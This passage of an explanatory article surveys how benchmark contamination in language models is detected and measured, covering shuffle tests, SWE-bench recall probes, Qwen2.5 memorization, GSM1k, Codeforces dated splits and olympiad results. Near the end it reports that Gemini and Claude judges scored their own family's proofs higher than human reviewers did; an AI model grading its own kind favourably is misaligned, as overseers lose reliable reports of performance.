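An auditor using any of these methods can't know how often it will wrongly flag a model. Oren and colleagues designed a test with a known false positive rate, based on the order of the questions. Most benchmarks are *exchangeable*, meaning that their questions could just as well come in any order. But the file on the web has one particular order, and a model trained on several copies of it has learned something about which question follows which. The model should therefore assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one.

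An auditor can shuffle a benchmark's questions 99 times and compute the probability the model gives to each shuffled version and to the published order. If the model has never seen the benchmark and the published order was itself random, each of the 100 orders has the same 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable, because the model's probabilities can't depend on which order was published. An auditor who concludes that the model has seen the benchmark only when the published order ranks first will therefore be wrong about such a model 1% of the time.

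This holds even if the model has odd biases. It may, for example, give higher probabilities to orders that put similar questions together, but it does so for all 100 orders alike. In general, if the auditor makes m shuffles and k of them are more probable than the published order, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

and an auditor who raises the alarm only when p is at most 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of a false accusation.

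The drawback is that p can't fall below 1/(m + 1), so a very small p-value takes an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also use a faster version. They divide the benchmark into, say, 50 blocks of neighbouring questions and compute for each block

sᵢ = log p(published order) − average of log p(shuffled orders)

If the model hasn't seen the benchmark, these differences should average to zero. A t-test, the standard check of whether an average differs from zero by more than chance would explain, gives the p-value. With this test, the guarantee is only approximate and assumes the questions are independent of one another.

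Oren and colleagues tested their method on a model with 1.4 billion weights, which they trained on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. The method missed all three sets that were included once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven that were included ten or more times, with a largest p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Their conference slides give a detection rate of around 50% for sets included two to four times.

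Oren and colleagues then tested LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B and two older models on eight public benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The main exception was Mistral's result on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, which had a p-value of 0.001. They treat this result as borderline. With about thirty tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low roughly 3% of the time.

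The guarantee fails if the questions weren't published in random order. For 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU, the method flagged GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or a model trained only on medical literature. Neither can have seen the questions, so the order of the questions in those files must follow some pattern. Test authors could prevent this by shuffling their questions before publishing them.

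A high p-value is much weaker evidence that a test was absent from the training data than a low one is that it was present. The method can't detect paraphrases, single copies, or questions that reached the training data in a different order from the published one. It also requires the model's probabilities. Companies now reveal few of these for their leading models, so in practice the method is least useful for the models people argue about most.

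### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI began to doubt SWE-bench Verified, the programming test that it abandoned in February 2026, after finding that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, a solution passes only if it includes a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who follows Django might know that too, so this example shows that the model knew the project's later history, but not necessarily the test.

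OpenAI then looked for more direct evidence by using GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each task for 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that its questions hadn't revealed too much. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced word for word a comment that the programmers had removed along with the faulty code. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced details of the task's description and the exact lines that the repair had changed.

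It is hard to see how the models could have done this without training on the repairs or something very close to them. But OpenAI published only examples and did not say how many of the 500 tasks its probe had flagged or how many points of the models' scores came from recall. When it ran the same probe on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete repair verbatim.

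OpenAI's other finding was that some tests were flawed, which is a separate problem. Its engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description didn't mention. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly gave this as the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. OpenAI had picked the 138 because models failed them, so we should expect more flaws there than elsewhere. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

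Flawed tests lower scores, but recall helps most on these otherwise unfair tasks, because a model that remembers the original repair also remembers the function name that the test requires. OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, for this reason. The Decoder adds that OpenAI may have had a commercial motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make its competitors look better than they are. That motive doesn't account for the verbatim quotations, and OpenAI also implicated its own model.

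### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

In 2025, several research groups reported that reinforcement learning improved the mathematics scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random, and so gave no information about which answers were right. Random rewards barely helped Meta's Llama models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, considered two explanations. Either Qwen was so good at mathematics that almost any further training helped, or it had already seen the test problems and the training only made it better at recalling them.

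They gave the models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often a model wrote the rest exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems from an older benchmark called MATH, and AMC and AIME are American school competitions. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, although the missing part often contained information needed to solve them. Llama, which is similar in size, managed 2.4%, a baseline for how often such a model can guess the endings. On the recent LiveMathBench, Qwen's figure fell to 2%. The contamination was uneven, since Qwen could complete almost nothing from Minerva Math even though it had been public since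 2022.

Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, so that the test could not have been in the training data. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, along with their fractions, squares and cubes, into expressions of 1 to 20 steps. Qwen's accuracy fell gradually as the expressions grew longer, as we would expect from a model that calculates each step with some risk of error. They then trained Qwen on the 5-step and 10-step problems. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and surpassed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

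They also suggest how random rewards could help a model recall memorized answers. The training method limits how much a token's probability can change at once, to 20% up or down in their example. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit ever applies. Random rewards therefore tend to raise probabilities that are already high, and a memorized answer consists largely of such tokens. A token at 0.5 can reach either limit, so it has no such bias.

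The completions are strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had trained on MATH-500 problems. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that this training explains the effect of random rewards. Long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, and Wu and colleagues had to use a different reward for them, which gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. A fairer comparison would use new competition problems of the same kind. Qwen also learned more from correct rewards on the fresh arithmetic than Llama did, so the contamination doesn't mean that Qwen is bad at mathematics.

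### How much exposure raises a score

Showing that a model has seen a test doesn't tell us what it would have scored without seeing it. To find out, researchers have to deliberately train models on the test and compare them with models that haven't seen it.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in their data. The test set has 5,000 problems, and a model has to write out a solution to each. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as badly as those trained on none, while those trained on around 100 scored almost the maximum. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to practically zero at every level of contamination they report, so the models had learned only the exact items.

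Even a single copy left a trace in the probabilities. For each number of copies, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

where L is the average of −log p over the tokens of the correct solutions and C is the amount of computation spent on training. E is the error that would remain however much computation one spent. For clean data, E was about 3.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of under 3% for each correct token. Almost all the contaminated models did better than that, including those with only one copy. If the curve holds that far out, no amount of training on the clean data could have achieved the same. Yet one copy did nothing for the score, because a model that has become somewhat better at predicting each token of a long solution still can't write the whole solution.

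Randomness in how a model chooses tokens can easily disrupt a memorized solution. Schaeffer and colleagues first had the models always choose the most probable token, then had them choose at random according to the probabilities. This change cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with little or no contamination. The drop was largest for long solutions, since a single wrong token can lead the model away from the memorized text.

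The largest of these models has 344 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. A hundred copies of MATH made up about 2% of its training text, but would make up only about 0.001% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. However, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold for a frontier model could be higher or lower than 100 copies.

The effect of exposure also fades with further training. When Schaeffer and colleagues continued training their models on fresh text, clean models got better at predicting the MATH solutions and heavily contaminated ones got worse. Training on MATH's separate practice problems similarly helped models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test and hurt those that had seen more, apparently because the latter forgot the memorized solutions faster than they learned to solve problems. A drop in the score after relevant practice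 can therefore be a sign of contamination.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt et al., 2024), the source of the finding about overtrained models, examined weight decay as one cause of this forgetting. Developers commonly use this technique, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, so the effect of any earlier step gradually wears off. Stronger weight decay made the model forget faster. But the model forgot faster than weight decay alone would imply, even for test items it had seen 144 times, and it also forgot without any weight decay. All this concerns exposure early in training. Test items seen in the last stage, such as reinforcement learning, have little or no later training to dilute their effect.

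*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of such late exposure on larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. It used 2,048 small programming tasks, each with one value missing and four options to choose from. A private list arbitrarily assigned a right option to each task's code name. The task contained no clue to the answer, so a model without the list could only guess and would score 25%.

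Singh trained two add-ons for each model and each of the two programming languages. One add-on learned the answers to half of the tasks, and the other learned the answers to the rest. Each task could then be tested on one version of the model that had seen its answer and one that hadn't, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not affect the result. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the language. The gain was almost the same for reworded tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points), and it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also changed the names and structure of the data in the task.

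The kind of material leaked may explain why this result seems to contradict that of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose models lost their entire gain when the wording changed. Singh's experiment leaked a single fact, the link between a code name and a value, and the reworded task still relied on that link. A model trained on the MATH solutions had to reproduce a long text from a familiar beginning. Leaked answers may therefore survive rewording better in multiple-choice tests than in tests that require full solutions, although the difference in model size could also explain the results.

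The gains in *LeakScale* are modest, given that the training repeated each record 32 times and nothing was trained afterward. Singh had also reduced the strength of the add-ons to between 28% and 44%, and a different setting would probably have given different numbers. The experiment shows that exposure can raise a score on tasks where ability contributes nothing, but it doesn't give a figure to subtract from another model's published score.

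## Do models keep their scores on problems written after they were trained?

Testers can give a model problems written after its training ended, instead of estimating how much exposure has added to a published score. One way is a *replica test*, in which they write new problems to match an old public test in style and difficulty. The other is a *dated split*, in which they take a source that publishes problems regularly, such as a programming contest site, and compare the model's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff.

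Both methods measure the gap between scores on old problems and scores on new ones. People who write a replica can control its difficulty, but they have to show that it matches the original. In a dated split, the testers can't make the new problems harder, because other people wrote them for other purposes. But the testers have to know the model's true training cutoff and assume that the problems stayed equally hard over the years.

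### A replica of a school arithmetic test

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In a typical one, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year (624). By June 2024, the top models scored over 95%.

Zhang and colleagues, whose study of grade school arithmetic came up earlier, commissioned a replica of GSM8K called GSM1k. The problem writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with about the same number of steps, without using language models. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 remained after other people solved them independently and reviewers checked them. The researchers then picked 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, since models tend to do worse with large numbers.

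If the new problems were harder than the old ones, models would score lower on them even without contamination. As a check, 19 people who had not helped write GSM1k were shown sets of four old problems and one new one, and were rewarded for finding the new one. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Over 1,205 attempts, that is about 22 extra correct picks, which could well be chance.

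Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new problems seem to be no harder, and perhaps slightly easier. But that is about 61 problems against 57 in total, too few to detect a small difference in difficulty. Some models, especially in the Claude family, also did a little better on GSM1k than on GSM8K. If the new problems are easier, the true gaps are somewhat larger than the measured ones.

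Zhang and colleagues tested the models in the spring and summer of 2024. The models whose scores fell most scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. An earlier version of the study reported drops of up to 13 points, and the researchers' summary on the website of their company, Scale AI, still gives that figure.

Almost every version and size of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. So did some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The frontier models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, showed little or no drop.

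Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, but it still solved over half of them. Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many weights, solved about as many. A model that could only repeat memorized answers would have solved almost none. So Phi-2's GSM8K score was inflated, but most of it came from an ability that also worked on new problems.

The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Models that assigned it higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that some models had partly memorized the test, but there were exceptions. The model Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Another model, Llemma, had hardly any gap, even though its open training data is known to contain a few GSM8K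 problems.

A model can score higher on GSM8K than on new problems even if the GSM8K test items weren't in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training problems similar to those in GSM8K, or chose whichever version of their model scored best on the benchmark.

### The arithmetic of the score gap

Suppose a model has memorized a share c of the old test and answers those items with accuracy m. On all other problems, old or new, its accuracy is g. Then

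old score = c·m + (1 − c)·g

new score = g

score gap = c·m + (1 − c)·g − g = c(m − g)

If a model scores 95% on the old test and 91% on the new one, and always answers memorized items correctly (m = 1), then the gap is 0.04 = c × 0.09, so c is about 0.44. The model could have memorized 44% of the old test even though its score fell by only 4 points, because it would have solved 91% of those items anyway and memorization could help only with the remaining 9%.

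The table shows the gap that the same amount of memorization would produce in models of different ability.

| Share of the old test memorized | Score on new problems | Score on the old test | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| 44% | 50% | 72% | 22 points |
| 44% | 91% | 95% | 4 points |
| 44% | 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 points |

A model with a larger gap may also have memorized less. Since m can't be more than 1, c must be at least the gap divided by (1 − g). For Phi-2, with a gap of 6 points and a new score a little over 50%, the minimum is about 12%. The model in the example has a smaller gap but must have memorized at least 44%.

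These estimates of c are rough. With 1,205 new problems, a score of 91% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so from this alone c could be anywhere from about a third to just over a half. The formula also assumes that the memorized items are as hard as the others. If the model memorized mostly easy items that it could have solved anyway, the gap would be smaller for the same c.

A small gap is therefore poor evidence that a developer kept the test out of its training data. Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the frontier models' small gaps. The developers may have removed test items more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a noticeable gap, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data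 for only its largest model. The formula also supports this explanation, since equal contamination leaves a smaller gap in a stronger model.

The evidence that a model can solve such problems is g, its score on the new ones. A model that solves 91% of them can't be relying on exact copies, or on paraphrases unless the writers happened to repeat old problems. It may still have learned the templates, because school arithmetic has a limited stock of them and the writers worked from GSM8K examples. Generated variations of a problem, as in GSM-Symbolic, test this more directly.

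### Codeforces before and after September 2021

The contest site Codeforces has published programming problems since 2010. A program solves a problem if it gives the right output for every test case. In March 2023, just after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the programmer Horace He tried the model on some of the site's easiest problems. He tweeted that it had solved 10 out of 10 problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones.

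If GPT-4 had been equally likely to solve any of the 20 problems, the chance of all ten successes falling among the older ones would have been 1 in 184,756. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation, but the newer problems could have been harder. A test by Narayanan and Kapoor makes this less likely. They reported in AI Snake Oil that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September, and such problems are unlikely to have become much harder within a week. When they gave GPT-4 only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the right contest, though it could not access the internet.

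GPT-4 did almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, but its score collapsed on new Codeforces problems. Under the formula, both can happen in a contaminated model. On new school arithmetic, g was already high, which left little room for a gap. On new Codeforces problems, g was close to zero, so the gap was close to c·m and almost everything the model had memorized added to it.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, followed up He's observation by testing GPT-4 on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before its training cutoff and 1,378 from after it. For each problem, they measured the share of test cases that GPT-4's program passed and counted how often the problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. If GPT-4 had learned from copies of the problems, it should have done better on widely copied ones, but only among those from before the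 cutoff.

The results fit this prediction. For problems published before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of mentions was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case, after adjusting for difficulty. For problems published after the cutoff, the figure was 0.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4% to 1.4%. If GPT-4 had done better on widely copied problems because they were simpler or clearer, it should also have done better on the widely copied new ones.

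The effect was modest, however. If the logarithm is the natural one, the odds of passing a test case were about 36% higher for a problem with a thousand mentions than for a problem with one, which would raise a 50% chance to about 58%. Mentions on GitHub are only a rough guide to copies in the training data, so the true effect of copies may be larger.

The evidence was weaker for GPT-3.5. The increase was 2.5% before the cutoff and 1.4% after it, and the confidence intervals overlapped. In the published version of the study, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts and colleagues note that only GPT-4's intervals were clearly separate.

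They also tried Project Euler, a site with mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program, but the models had to give the answer directly. Among the older puzzles, GPT-4 again did better on those with more mentions, but no model solved any of the 73 from after September 2021. This agrees with He's result, though with no successes we can't tell whether copies still made a difference after the cutoff.

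### LiveCodeBench

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) turned the dated split into a permanent benchmark. The researchers collected problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and recorded the date of each contest, so a tester can select only the problems that are newer than a given model. The published version had 612 problems from May 2023 to August 2024, and the researchers tested 52 models.

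On the LeetCode problems, the scores of several models dropped sharply, each at a different time:

| Model | Score drops on problems published after |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 33B coding model | August 2023 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | October 2023 |
| Mistral's Codestral | January 2024 |
| Anthropic's Claude-3S | April 2024 |

Jain and colleagues note that such drops coincide with the models' release or cutoff dates. In one place they give April 2023 for the Claude model, but this must be a mistake, because the collection begins in May 2023.

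The best evidence here is that the models' scores dropped at different times. If LeetCode had started setting harder problems, all the models should have done worse from the same month. The sizes of the drops are less certain, because each two-month period had only about 40 LeetCode problems. For a model that solves half of them, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way.

Jain and colleagues also compared the results with scores on HumanEval, an older set of programming problems. Some models did well on both tests, while others, mainly open models with additional training, did well only on HumanEval. This suggests that some developers had fitted their models to the older test. But HumanEval is also easier, so fitting may not explain the whole difference in scores.

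The newest results are much higher. In Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a ranking by an independent testing company, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5% on 1 September 2026, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 89.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 89.5%. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o had scored 43.4%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the scores no longer separate them.

But these scores don't show how the latest models do on problems written after their training. According to systems-analysis.ru, the latest public release of LiveCodeBench as of July 2026 had 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025. The leading models came out more than a year later, so their training data could have included all of these problems.

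The ranking does give some reason to doubt that memorized problems explain most of the rise. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 83.9%. It can't have trained on the last of the problems, although it may have seen many of the older ones. Later models could have trained on all of them, yet the best is only about 7 points ahead, and some are behind, such as GPT-5.6 Sol at 82.6%. Access to the remaining problems doesn't seem to have helped the later models much, but we would need their scores on newer problems to be sure.

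Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a successor, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, with harder problems from Codeforces and international contests. They collect each problem when the contest starts, before any solutions or hints are online, according to PPC Land's *new benchmark reveals ai coding limitations despite industry claims*. With one attempt per problem, OpenAI's o4-mini reached a rating of 1,793 on the scale that contest sites use to rank competitors.

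Jain and colleagues cite a Codeforces rating of 392 for GPT-4, which put it in the bottom 5%. AI Snake Oil points out that OpenAI used recent problems for that rating, so memorization did not inflate it. The ratings can't be compared exactly because they come from different problems and procedures, but the difference is far too large for method alone to explain. Models have become much better at new programming problems since He's tweet.

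### Uncertain cutoffs and later updates

A dated split is only as good as the date of the cutoff. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had trained on a small amount of data from after September 2021, so some of the "new" problems may not have been new to it. If the model has memorized a share d of the supposedly new problems, its score on them becomes d·m + (1 − d)·g, and the gap shrinks to

(c − d)(m − g)

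For example, let g = 0.3, m = 1, c = 0.6 and d = 0.2. The model scores 72% on the old problems and 44% on the supposedly new ones. The gap is 28 points, but it would have been 42 with truly new problems. More seriously, the model appears to solve 44% of new problems when it really solves 30%. A cutoff that is too early makes the contamination look smaller and the model look more capable.

When the developer hasn't published a cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date, which is safer. Some problems that the model never saw then count as old, which also shrinks the gap, but the score on the new problems is still a fair measure of ability. However, few new problems may be left. Roberts and colleagues had this difficulty with Google's Code Bison, which had a cutoff of February 2023. Their collection ended in June 2023, and with only four months of new Codeforces problems, the margin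 of error was too wide for a firm conclusion.

Problems published after a model's release may still enter its training data if the developer keeps training it and offers the new version under the same name. Roberts and colleagues avoided this by using versions with fixed dates, such as the GPT-4 of 14 March 2023. Some entries in the Vals AI ranking, such as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet Latest", don't identify a dated version. Testers also have to switch off web search, since a model may use it to find solutions to a recent contest.

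Replica tests also become outdated. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k problems to the companies that run them. They thought it unlikely that the companies would train on these problems, but kept a few in reserve in case they did. They promised to publish all of GSM1k by June 2025. A model trained since then could have had the replica as well as the original in its training data, so we could no longer use its GSM1k score to judge how it does on new problems.

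### Harder problems and reused ones

Contest problems can become harder over the years, which would lower scores after any cutoff date. Roberts and colleagues compared the difficulty ratings and topics of problems from before and after September 2021 and found no significant differences. However, the median length of the inputs in the public test cases, which appear with the problem, had risen from 18 to 38 characters. In the private test cases, which the site uses for grading, it had risen only from 21 to 27. After the cutoff, the models unexpectedly did better on the private cases than on the public ones, perhaps because shorter inputs are easier to handle. So problems with equal difficulty ratings may not be equally hard for a model.

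Testers can reduce this problem by comparing models with different cutoffs on the same problems. Suppose one model's training data ends in September and a second model's ends the following March, and both solve 60% of the problems from before September. On problems from the months in between, the first model solves 40% and the second 55%. If these problems are harder, they should be harder for both models, so difficulty accounts for roughly 5 of the 20 points the first model lost. The other 15 are the second model's advantage from having had the problems in its training data. This assumes that harder problems lower both scores equally, which is more plausible for models of similar ability.

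A problem published after the cutoff may also not be new. LeetCode, for example, specializes in the kind of question that companies ask in job interviews, and its contests may include questions that have circulated among applicants for years. If the model has seen an older version, the problem belongs to the share d, and the model's accuracy on new problems looks higher than it is, just as with a mistaken cutoff.

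Testers can search the web for each new problem and discard any with an obvious predecessor, though this will miss many near-duplicates. A high score on problems written after the cutoff is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the model had seen the exact problems, and somewhat weaker evidence against the claim that it had seen paraphrases of them. A sceptic can still argue that the model had seen the template or the method.

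## What have newly set olympiads and contests shown?

Mathematics competitions are good tests of language models because they produce new problems every year. The organizers vet the problems for originality, since a contestant who had already seen one would have an unfair advantage. They release the problems on a known day, so a tester can work out which models existed beforehand. Many people also sit the same exam, and their results show whether this year's problems were harder than last year's. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, had to recruit people to check that their replica was as hard as GSM8K.

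Researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an institute in Sofia, use competitions in this way for their website MathArena. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025. Each model attempts every problem four times, and its score is the average. For problems with short answers, a program compares the model's answer with the official one. A language model then checks the program's result, and a person settles any disagreement.

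They normally test existing models within hours or days of a competition. In theory, a company could train its model on the problems in that time, but training usually takes much longer. Models that come out later get a warning label on the website.

### The AIME papers of 2024 and 2025

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has two papers of 15 problems each year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps. Balunovic and colleagues compared each model's scores on the 2025 problems with its scores on the 2024 problems, which had by then been online for a year.

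They used the contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Suppose the 95th-percentile score was 60% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Then a model that scores 55% on the 2025 problems should score about 60% on the 2024 problems. If it scores 75%, the difference in difficulty doesn't explain the extra 15 points.

Many models had an unexplained excess of 10 to 20 points on AIME 2024, and QwQ-Preview-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, had one of about 40 points. That model scored 33% on AIME 2025. If it could also solve about a third of the 2024 problems without memorization, and memorization explains the whole excess, then by the formula for the score gap it had memorized at least 0.40/0.67, or about 60%, of the 2024 problems. Wu and colleagues' test also suggests memorization in another Qwen model, which could complete a fifth of the AIME 2024 problems word for word but none from AIME 2025.

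The same comparison for HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, gave a much smaller discrepancy. Balunovic and colleagues suggest this is because HMMT is less prominent, so fewer developers have its problems in their training data. The adjustment assumes that whatever makes an exam harder for people makes it equally harder for models. If that assumption were badly wrong, we would expect a large discrepancy for HMMT as well.

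The objection was right about AIME 2024, but that doesn't mean the models were poor at mathematics. On four 2025 contests graded on final answers (AIME, HMMT and two more university tournaments), GPT-5 averaged 91.3%, Grok 4 Fast 90.6% and Grok 4 90.4%. All three models came out after those contests, Grok 4 in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so a sceptic can say that these problems were in their training data too.

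Older models are better evidence. The table gives the scores of four OpenAI models on the two contests of February 2025.

| Model | Release | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 81.7% | 48.3% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Top 1% of contestants | | 84.4% | 66.8% |

The first three models can't have trained on the official problems, yet o3-mini did about as well as the top 1% of contestants. Exposure to those problems therefore can't explain the jump from GPT-4o to o3-mini. Between those two models, developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. Only the last improvement, from o3-mini to GPT-5, could be partly due to exposure to the problems.

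These percentages are less precise than they look. MathArena gives o3-mini's AIME score a margin of error of 6.1 points, which assumes that its 120 answers are independent. But those answers are four attempts at each of 30 problems, and attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If only the 30 problems count as independent, the margin doubles to about 12 points, and o3-mini's small lead over the top 1% is too small to distinguish from chance.

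In 2023, none of the models that Roberts and colleagues tried could solve the newer puzzles on the site Project Euler. MathArena also includes Project Euler, and GPT-5 solved 55% of 20 recent puzzles. GPT-5 was allowed to write and run programs, as human solvers do, while the 2023 models had to give the answer directly, so not all of the improvement is due to the models themselves.

In 2026, contests graded on final answers stopped being informative about the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the MathArena team's later paper, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026. GPT-5.5 came out in April, two months after those contests.

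### New problems with old relatives

A competition problem can be new to the people who wrote it and still closely resemble one already online. Balunovic and colleagues looked for similar problems with OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, and added two that another researcher had pointed out. They list matches for 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT 2025 problems. These were mostly easier problems, and they judged that the overall results still stood. The true AIME count could be higher than eight, since such a search can miss matches.

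The very first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. On the question site Quora, somebody had asked in what bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7 without a remainder. To solve either one, write

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56

so b + 7 has to divide 56. Since b is greater than 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, which makes b either 21 or 49. The AIME answer is their sum, 70. A model that had learned the answer to the Quora question only had to recognize what 17 and 97 stand for and add two numbers. This is very nearly the item in other words.

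The problems in another pair on the list are much less alike. Problem 2 of the second AIME paper asks for the sum of all positive integers n such that n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9). The similar problem, from a mathematics forum, asks when one simple expression in n divides another, with different numbers and no product. The same trick solves both. Setting n = −2 makes n + 2 zero and the product 3 × 1 × 13 = 39. So n + 2 must divide 39, n can be 1, 11 or 37, and the answer is 49. Anyone who learned the trick from the forum still has to apply it to a new expression, so the data contained at most a template for the AIME problem, and arguably only a method.

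o3-mini solved 26 of the 30 problems (86.7%). Even if it solved all eight of the problems in question only because it had seen similar ones, it still solved 18 of the other 22, or 82%. For HMMT, the only similar problem, a puzzle about the longest path along the lines of a 3 × 3 grid, makes almost no difference.

### Proofs at the USA Mathematical Olympiad

Another weakness of short-answer contests is that a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, such as spotting a pattern in small cases and assuming that it continues. Contestants who do well enough on the AIME go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where they have to prove their answers to six problems worth 7 points each.

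In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the problems from the March 2025 USAMO. Two graders independently marked each solution, from a group of four who had all been on their country's IMO team or in the final selection for it. The USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so the researchers wrote their own from solutions on a competition mathematics forum. They began testing within hours of the problems' release, but tested five of the models later, when the graders could partly tell which model had written each solution.

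A version of DeepSeek-R1 from late May scored highest, with 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 scored 9.1 and o4-mini scored 8.0. The other seven models each scored 2 points or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

o3-mini was one of the seven. It had solved 87% of AIME 2025 and now scored 0.9 points, or about 2%. Both sets of problems were new to it, so contamination can't account for the difference. It had learned to find numerical answers much better than it had learned to write proofs, and some of the mistakes look like by-products of its kind of training. Developers had rewarded models for putting a final answer in a box, and many of them drew boxes where nobody had asked for one. QwQ worked out, correctly, that the solution to Problem 5 was all even numbers. Then it talked itself into wanting a single number and boxed a 2.

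A year later the scores were very different. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports USAMO 2026 scores of 95.2% for GPT-5.4, 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three language models marked the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. The review mattered because the Gemini judge had given Gemini's proofs 85.7% and the Claude judge had given Claude's 58.9%, both higher than the final scores. The judges and the human reviewers hardly differed on GPT-5.4's proofs, which were nearly perfect.

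The contest ended on 22 March (Enterprise DNA, 2026). GPT-5.4 came out that same month, so a cautious reader may prefer the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February. GPT-5.5, which came out in April, had the best score, 98.2%.

For comparison, *Beyond Benchmarks* says the best model released before USAMO 2025 scored just under 5%. Petrov and colleagues say Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, was also already out. The two papers come from the same group and can't both be right, but the improvement in one year is very large from either starting point.

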